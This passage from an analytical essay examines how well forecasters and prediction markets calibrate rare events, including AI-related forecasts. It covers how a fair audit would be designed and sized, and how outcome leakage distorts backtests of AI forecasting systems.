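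*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared prices with outcomes for 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le fitted the equation logit(P) = a + b × logit(p), where p is the price, P is how often events at that price happened, and logit(p) means ln(p/(1 − p)). If a is 0 and b is 1, prices match frequencies. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so long shots are overpriced.

On Kalshi, the average b rose from 0.99 in the last hour of trading to 1.32 more than a month ahead. For political contracts more than a month ahead, it was 1.73. With a set to zero, a political contract priced at 10 cents that far ahead would have about a 2% chance of paying out. For weather contracts in the last hour of trading, b was 0.69, and a 10-cent contract would have about an 18% chance. A market price of 10% can therefore be much too high or much too low, depending on the subject and the lead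 time. Le excluded prices below 5 cents, where a one-cent change greatly changes the logit.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, did include the cheapest contracts. They calculated what buyers on Polymarket would have earned by holding every contract bought for less than 10 cents until the outcome was known. Buyers would have lost 19% of the money they spent, although the margin of error is wide enough to include no loss. The average loss would have been 6% if each market counted equally, but buyers would have gained an average of 4% if related markets were grouped into events and each event counted equally.

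The results differ because a single event can contain many markets. The 2024 presidential election had a separate market for each candidate, and only one candidate could win. Long shots did worse in events with many markets, and those events carry more weight if every market counts separately. Anyone compiling a list of surprise questions would likewise have to decide whether an election with ten outsiders is one question or ten.

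For a contract that costs 5 cents, the three results would mean that the event happens 4.0%, 4.7% or 5.2% of the time, so they are closer than they look. In politics, long shots lost money both in total and when each market counted equally, so there is no sign that traders generally underestimate political upsets.

| Record | Source | Questions | Lead time | Result at low probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
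| Good Judgment Project | Tetlock and colleagues | Over 400 | Short | Question writers avoided events below 10% |
| Borders and nuclear status | Tetlock and colleagues | 82 | 5, 10 and 25 years | Events rated at 0% happened at most 9% of the time |
| PredictionBook | *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* | 14,033 | Over five years for 1,369 predictions | Events happened less often than forecast |
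| Metaculus | *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* | 798 | Seldom as long as five years | Events at all probabilities together happened less often than forecast |
| Kalshi | Le | 210,608 | From under an hour to over a month | Long shots overpriced at long lead times; no data below 5 cents |
| Polymarket | Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe | 591,187 markets in 250,307 events | Under three and a half years | Contracts below 10 cents lost 6% by market and gained 4% by event |

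The border forecasts underestimated dramatic change, as critics who cite Brexit and Damascus could say forecasters habitually do, but forecasts on the platforms and in the political markets mostly overestimated it. None of these records can show whether someone who says 0.38% should have said 3%.

### Questions nobody asked

A forecasting record can include an event only if somebody asked about it beforehand. Metaculus's question on COVID-19 infections dates from late January 2020, and nobody could have asked about that virus a year earlier because nobody knew of it. A forecaster in 2019 could have answered a general question about pandemics, but the best-known forecasts of COVID-19 all date from after the outbreak began.

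The Ukraine question also opened late, after the American warning of December 2021, so its first forecasts of about 35% already reflected that warning. A question opened in 2019 with the same deadline would probably have started much lower, making the invasion look like a bigger surprise. People tend to write questions about dangers that are already in the news, so platforms have less data on dangers that nobody saw coming.

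An event that nobody asked about can also upset forecasts on other subjects. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* gives the example of the pandemic, which probably affected many predictions made in 2015. A hundred forecasts made that year may therefore provide far fewer than a hundred independent tests of skill.

This gap matters more for the events that might lead to an AI catastrophe than for the catastrophe itself, whose probability people have been estimating for years. If nobody thinks to ask about an important step, forecasters can have an excellent record on the steps people did ask about and still miss the danger.

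### Metaculus's record on AI

Metaculus's early forecasts about AI looked accurate. In 2018 and 2019 Metaculus ran a tournament of 100 questions with the AI Index, a project that tracks progress in the field. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) gives an average Brier score of 0.146 for the questions that had resolved by then, though many had not.

Later results were worse. Someone calculated that Metaculus's combined forecasts on AI had a Brier score of 0.237 and called this near chance, since always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus replied that this figure covered only a small subset of its questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the score was 0.207, and a version that gave more weight to forecasters with good records scored 0.182.

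Metaculus also pointed out that even a forecaster who knows an event's true probability will on average score worse than 0.207 if that probability is between 30% and 70%. Its staff simulated the 64 questions on the assumption that the site's forecasts were perfectly calibrated, and the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The simulation is a good answer to the charge that the forecasts were worthless, but it also means that 64 questions are too few to show that they were well calibrated. A constant forecast of 50% is also an easy benchmark to beat. If a third of the events had happened, someone who said 33% every time would have scored 0.222.

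Metaculus did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. Its combined forecast scored 0.096 on a measure that averages the Brier score over every possible threshold, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread the probability evenly over the allowed range. Metaculus has an interest in reporting good results, but its staff conceded that a good record across AI questions doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast on any particular one.

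Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. On an earlier set of 41 Metaculus questions about whether some development would happen by a certain date, the typical forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, but only 11 did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a later experiment, which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems, where AI systems scored far above what most of the forecasters had thought likely.

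### What the XPT's participants expected of AI

In 2022, superforecasters and experts in the XPT answered questions about similar tests. Three years later, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
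|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result was a surprise event by the superforecasters' own probabilities. The experts had given it a probability 3.7 times as high. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios for each would make the full set about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But they were far from independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models raised all four results. The results are therefore evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, but much weaker evidence than 65 to 1.

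The tournament set these four questions in 2022, so nobody picked them for their outcomes, but they are only a small part of the record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

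Participants were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts more so. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only on AI. Their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general tendency to expect a lot from their own fields, as well as knowledge of AI.

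Forecasters did better on benchmarks once they had seen how fast the models were improving, as in the survey about 2025 that Epoch AI helped to analyse. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the survey's combined forecasts were too low on AI companies' revenue growth and too high on how prominent AI would become among the public's concerns. These forecasts looked only a year ahead, whereas XPT participants forecast up to three years ahead, so the results aren't directly comparable.

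### Whether more accurate forecasters see more risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 questions correlated with their estimates of various long-term risks. A positive correlation for AI risk would have been a reason to trust the higher estimates more. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result is awkward both for people who cite the superforecasters' misses on AI as a reason to raise the risk estimates and for people who cite superforecasters' general accuracy to defend the low ones. But it doesn't prove that forecasting skill and risk estimates are unrelated. Thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill only roughly, and most participants were fairly skilled, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The accuracy score also covered every subject, so it could hide a link between risk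 estimates and skill at forecasting AI in particular.

More XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent AI, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he has, someone who now trusts the two forecasts equally should be 90% confident that the experts' forecast was better. If he hasn't, that person should be only 52% confident that the superforecasters' forecast was better.

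## What a fair accounting would need

A fair accounting would start from a list of questions compiled before the outcomes were known, and it would keep every question on the list. For example, among warnings of invasion from 2016 to 2025, defenders of AI risk estimates cite one case, Ukraine. A fair accounting would also include the invasions that people feared but that never happened, and any that happened without anyone having feared them.

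### Drawing the pool

The auditor first has to define an invasion. One workable question is whether state A will send at least 1,000 troops into territory that state B's government controls, against that government's wishes, during a given calendar year. The auditor then needs a list of pairs of states for each year, drawn up by people who didn't know what would happen.

Two organisations have published suitable lists. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, has run a yearly survey for eighteen years, according to its *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (2025). Experts rate ongoing and potential conflicts by how likely they are in the coming year and how much they would affect US interests. Each survey covers thirty conflicts and draws on hundreds of experts, according to CFR's *Preventive Priorities Survey Launch*. Crisis Group, which works to prevent wars, has published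 a monthly bulletin called CrisisWatch since September 2003. It covered about 50 situations then and covers over 70 now, with alerts for the month ahead.

Ten editions of the CFR survey would give about 300 entries. The auditor would keep only those in which one state might invade another, and add any pairs of states that appear only in CrisisWatch. Suppose that leaves ten pairs a year, or 100 questions. Most of the answers will be "no", and the pool is drawn this way to include them.

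Both lists contain only conflicts that somebody was already worried about. To catch invasions that nobody feared, the auditor could list all pairs of neighbouring states and draw some at random each year. Most of the resulting questions would be trivially easy, so the auditor should report them separately.

A question should enter the pool only if its deadline has passed. Metaculus's question on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul had a deadline in September 2026 but resolved in August 2021. An auditor who collected all resolved questions in 2022 would have included it but left out questions with the same deadline about governments that were still standing. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found this mistake in tests of AI systems. At least 3.8% of the questions in one set had resolved early, and at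 least 10% of those in another were trivial to answer for anyone who knew when the set was compiled.

Writing the questions afterwards from news reports is worse, because newspapers seldom report coups that didn't happen. Paleka and colleagues cite a question, generated from the news, about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October.

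### Freezing and scoring the forecasts

Someone who can choose which day's forecast to score can make almost any forecast look good. Metaculus gave the invasion of Ukraine a 44% chance on 31 January 2022, for a Brier score of 0.31, and an 89% chance on 22 February, for a score of 0.01. An auditor who recorded the forecast on the last day of each month would include the first but not the second. Auditors have to set the dates by the calendar or the deadline, because an invasion that never happened has no date to count back from.

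Some forecasts will be missing, because platforms often open a question late, as Metaculus did with Ukraine. The auditor could fill such gaps with the benchmark forecast, so that nobody gains or loses from a missing forecast.

The simplest benchmark is a base rate, such as how often listed pairs went to war in the previous decade. The CFR ratings could be another, once the auditor has checked how often each rating preceded an invasion in earlier editions. Where a market existed, its price is the hardest benchmark to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed ForecastBench, a continuing test that gives AI systems and superforecasters the same kinds of question. For questions taken from markets and forecasting platforms, the forecasters could see a recent price or combined forecast. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the figure they saw, and none did significantly better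 once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent score without improving on the market price.

The auditor should also choose one scoring rule in advance and apply it separately to likely and unlikely events. Paleka and colleagues show why with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but can only guess at the coin flips has an average Brier score of 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but scores a moderately good 0.15 on the coin flips averages about 0.10 and appears better. The auditor should group events by the benchmark's probability, never by the outcome, for the reason Lerch and colleagues give.

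### Counting linked questions once

An auditor could ask whether each of 100 cardinals will become pope, but the 100 answers would be linked because only one cardinal can. Metaculus's questions on whether Russia would invade Ukraine, whether Kyiv would fall and whether three of six cities would fall were linked in a similar way. The auditor could average the scores within each group of linked questions and count the average once. Metaculus's mediocre score on the invasion and its poor early score on Kyiv would then be part of a single entry.

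Linked questions also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 who treats the result of the next US presidential election as certain and answers every question about 2025 on that assumption. Half the time, this forecaster scores extremely well on dozens of questions, and an honest forecaster who allowed for both results will seldom win. The winner of one contest on events in 2022 admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning, not the accuracy of each one. This strategy is much less likely to succeed in an audit that covers several separate periods.

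The same pair of states often stays on a list for years. Suppose the 100 invasion questions cover 20 pairs for five years each, and outcomes within a pair have a correlation of 0.5. A standard formula divides the number of questions by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, which gives the equivalent of about 33 independent questions.

### How many questions an audit needs

Suppose forecasters gave about 1% to every event in a pool, and a critic says that such events happen 5% of the time. If an event happens, that outcome was five times as probable on the critic's figure as on the forecasters'; if it doesn't, that outcome was slightly less probable on the critic's figure, by a factor of 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The auditor multiplies the factors for all the questions to get a likelihood ratio. Two events in the first few questions would favour the critic by more than 20 to 1, but it would take 73 questions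 without an event to favour the forecasters by as much.

If the critic is right, the logarithm of the ratio rises by an average of 0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) = 0.0413 per question. A ratio of 20 to 1 has a logarithm of 3.00, so reaching it takes an average of 3.00/0.0413, or about 73 independent questions. If the forecasters are right, the logarithm falls by an average of 0.0247 per question, and reaching 20 to 1 in their favour takes about 121 questions. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs of rates, including the XPT's 3% and 0.38%.

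| Rates to tell apart | Average number of questions if the higher rate is true | Average number of questions if the lower rate is true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 1% | 73 | 121 |
| 3% and 0.38% | 83 | 160 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 213 | 445 |
| 5% and 3% | 521 | 613 |

An auditor who stopped at these averages would often have no clear answer. If the critic is right, 73 questions give only an even chance of a 20-to-1 result. With 200 questions, the chance is 88% if the critic is right and 86% if the forecasters are. The invasion pool is worth only about 33 questions, so the auditor would have to add coups, epidemics and other dangers, drawing each pool in the same way.

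Excluding a few questions can erase most of the evidence for one forecast over another. If 8 of 200 events happened, the evidence favours a forecast of 5% over one of 1% by 142 to 1. If the auditor drops three of the eight because their wording was ambiguous, the ratio falls to 1.1 to 1. The auditor should therefore publish every excluded question, the reason for excluding it, and the result with those questions included.

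Mistakes in recording outcomes matter almost as much. Paleka and colleagues report an error rate of 1–5% for one automated method. If 3% of the events that didn't happen were recorded as having happened, a true rate of 1% would look like about 4%. Somebody should check by hand every event recorded as having happened, which is feasible because there will be few of them.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's two forecasters

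In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters. F always states the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. They say it would take a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, which is far more than a few hundred questions. They conclude that a habit of overestimating very small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

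Their footnote gives only orders of magnitude. If G's minimum is ε, F's average advantage under the logarithmic score is proportional to ε², so the number of questions needed is proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million when ε is 0.01. The number is larger with the constants included, because F's average advantage is ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question, and a single score has a variance of 0.25, compared with about 0.1 in the footnote. For a 95% chance, the advantage has to be 1.645 times its standard error, so each forecaster needs 2 × 0.25 × 1.645²/0.000025² questions, or about 2.2 billion. Under the Brier score, each would need about two trillion, close to the footnote's figure.

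F and G give different forecasts on only 1% of the questions, so if both answer the same questions, the variance of the difference between their scores is only about ε²/4. The number of questions needed is then roughly 1.645² × 4/ε².

| Questions in the test | F and G answer different questions | F and G answer the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities from 0% to 100% | 2.2 billion each | 110,000 |
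| True probabilities from 0% to 1% only | 100,000 each | 1,100 |

The change matters even more for the Brier score, which needs only about 80,000 shared questions across the full range instead of two trillion. The table uses a normal approximation, which makes the 1,100 in the bottom right-hand cell slightly too low because only five or six of those events would happen. A closer calculation gives about 1,400.

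Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one person who puts the risk from AI at 1% and another who puts it at one in a million. If the two disagreed in the same way about 300 other independent events and none happened, the evidence would favour the second person by 20 to 1. Auditors could therefore detect the error of a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1%, and larger errors would show up sooner.

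The recalculation doesn't make a good general record useful evidence about tiny risks, because a practical test has to consist of rare events. The test needs about 14/ε of them, where ε is the lowest probability the forecaster ever gives. That is 3,700 events if the minimum is 0.38% and 14 million if it is one in a million. Real forecasters also differ in many ways besides their minimum, which adds noise.

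Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that the logarithmic score pushes people who are unsure towards the high end of their range. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% gets the best expected score by saying 5.05%, which sounds alarming from a person who sees an even chance that the danger is negligible. But if the person's uncertainty is well calibrated, events they forecast this way happen 5.05% of the time, so the number isn't inflated.

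### Whether machines could supply the records

No human will answer 1,400 questions about unlikely disasters with much care, but an AI system can do it in a day. The best systems are now about as accurate as good human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. A year earlier, they had led by 20 points.

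But more forecasts don't mean more events. Dominus counted 423,396 resolved forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions, but these covered only about 3,000 questions. If a thousand systems forecast the same invasion, the auditor learns a lot about how the systems differ but nothing more about how often invasions happen. About half the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so many involved unlikely events, but few of those questions resemble a war or an epidemic. Paleka and colleagues found that forecasting sites lean heavily towards their users' interests, such as sport and cryptocurrency.

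AI systems may also get their accuracy from human forecasts. On ForecastBench's index, always answering 50% scores 50 points. The benchmark's own baseline models had a median score of 51.5 when they didn't see the market price and 68.1 when they did, while repeating the price would have scored 70.9. These baselines are weaker than the best systems, which have search and other tools, but a good record on questions with a market price is weak evidence of accuracy on questions without one. No market can price human extinction, so a system that relied on prices could copy only people's published estimates.

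### Tests on past events

Researchers often test AI systems on past events because waiting for new ones takes years. These tests are unreliable because the systems' training data probably includes the outcomes. Without this problem, an auditor could test a system on the whole decade of invasion questions immediately.

Telling a model to forget what happened after a given date doesn't work. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only what anyone could have known before 2023. The models still did much better on events from before their training ended than on later ones. The instruction removed 48% of this gap overall, but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, probably because elections and wars get so much coverage. Later events might have been harder to predict, so Li and colleagues also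 compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. The model whose training data covered those months had a better Brier score (0.136) than the one whose data ended earlier (0.204), although the two were about equally accurate on events neither could have read about.

Search engines leak outcomes too. For *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues searched Google for material on 393 old Metaculus questions, using its date filter to exclude anything published after each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page still contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, a page gave the answer outright. On 93 questions from 2025, a model's Brier score improved from 0.24 with leak-free pages to 0.11 with the leakiest ones.

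Leaked information can also reveal that an event didn't happen. One question, opened in October 2021, was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The filter let through a CNN timeline of their conflict that ran to 2025 and included no war. An audit of invasion forecasts has to include cases like this, where no war occurred.

Leaks distort scores most on surprise events, which are what the AI debate is about. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) assumes that a leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome. The Brier score then improves by w(2 − w) times its leak-free value. Suppose a model would have given an invasion a 10% chance without a leak, and a leak moves the forecast halfway to the truth. If the invasion happened, the forecast rises to 55% and the score improves from 0.81 to 0.20. If it didn't, the forecast falls to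 5% and the score improves by less than 0.01, which is 1/81 of the improvement when the invasion happened.

Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a model on news-style documents that differed only in whether they stated the outcomes. At 64 documents per question, the largest amount tested, the Brier score of the copy given the outcomes improved by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted an even larger effect on the hardest questions, but the model made less use of its training documents there. A model could therefore appear good at forecasting surprises when it had only picked up traces of the outcomes in training.

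An auditor also cannot find the leak just by checking whether a model does worse on events after its training ended, because models legitimately have more information about the period just before that date. Zhang and Stadie applied a similar check to five leading models, using only events too recent to be in any of their training data, and the check still suggested a leak in four of them. Measuring a leak requires outside information, such as a comparable model that cannot have been trained on the outcomes.

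Another approach is to train models only on old text. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series with yearly cut-offs from 2013 to 2024, which would suit the invasion example. But these models have only 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so they are presumably poor forecasters. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a larger model on text published between 1700 and 1913. It scored 43% on an easy science test, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model. They also mention a model with a 1930 cut-off that could name the US president in 1936, so even old archives can contain later facts.

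For stronger models, *FutureSim* (2026) describes a sandbox that releases stored news articles one day at a time. This stops leaks through search, but the model's training must still end before the events begin. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a method that checks a model's claims one by one and makes it rewrite any answer that relies on later information. This method may miss many leaks, because Li and colleagues found that models could write reasoning with no trace of later events and still forecast suspiciously well.

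The safest record is one that machines build from now on by answering a fixed pool of questions before anyone knows the outcomes. If 20 independent episodes occurred each year, reaching 200 would take ten years.

### What a good score on wars would say about AI

Suppose the finished audit favours one forecaster over another by 20 to 1 on wars and epidemics. A reader who began with equal trust in the two should now be 95% confident that the first is better at such questions. The reader's confidence that the first is also better on AI catastrophe should depend on how likely the skill is to carry over. If the reader puts that chance at 10%, and thinks the record is irrelevant otherwise, the answer is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 50%, or 54.5%. If the chance is 80%, the answer is 86%. A million more questions about wars would raise these figures only to 55% and 90%, so beyond a certain point a bigger audit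 can't settle the argument.

Defenders of AI risk estimates would choose a number nearer 80%. They think someone who has forecast both invasions and epidemics well has shown general habits, such as starting from a sensible base rate and revising it by the right amount. Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor would choose one near zero, because they think AI catastrophe is too unlike anything people have forecast.

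People also disagree about how much skill can improve forecasts. Daniel Reeves, who has studied prediction markets, argues in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that most events people want to predict are about as chaotic as next month's weather, so simple methods achieve most of the possible accuracy and even a much more intelligent forecaster could add little. If he is right about wars, good forecasters will have similar scores on them, and small differences won't show who understands AI better.

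Alexander replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that world politics is more predictable than sport, and that some questions about AI may be more predictable still. Someone who understood AI and economics well enough might know almost everything there is to know about whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. If the same is true of catastrophe, good forecasts are possible in principle, which helps the defenders. But those forecasts would require a deep understanding of AI, which forecasting an invasion does not.

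An audit could still test two suspicions about the people behind the estimates. Critics suspect that high estimates come from people drawn to disaster stories. If those people also greatly overestimated the probability of invasions and epidemics, that would support the suspicion. If their forecasts were calibrated, general alarmism would be a poor explanation, although they could still be alarmist about AI in particular, the bias Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The opposite suspicion is that superforecasters are too confident that the status quo will continue. If events they put at 1% happened 5% of the time, their 0.38% estimate for extinction through AI would deserve less trust.

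The auditor could also measure how far forecasting skill carries over between subjects by picking the best forecasters on the war questions alone and checking how well they did on epidemics and AI accidents. If their advantage shrank as the subjects became less like war, the critics' low number would look reasonable. If it held up, readers would have a reason to raise their own. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept some carryover, because they agree that a good record on AI milestones is evidence about future milestones. They don't extend this to extinction, where no forecast has ever resolved.
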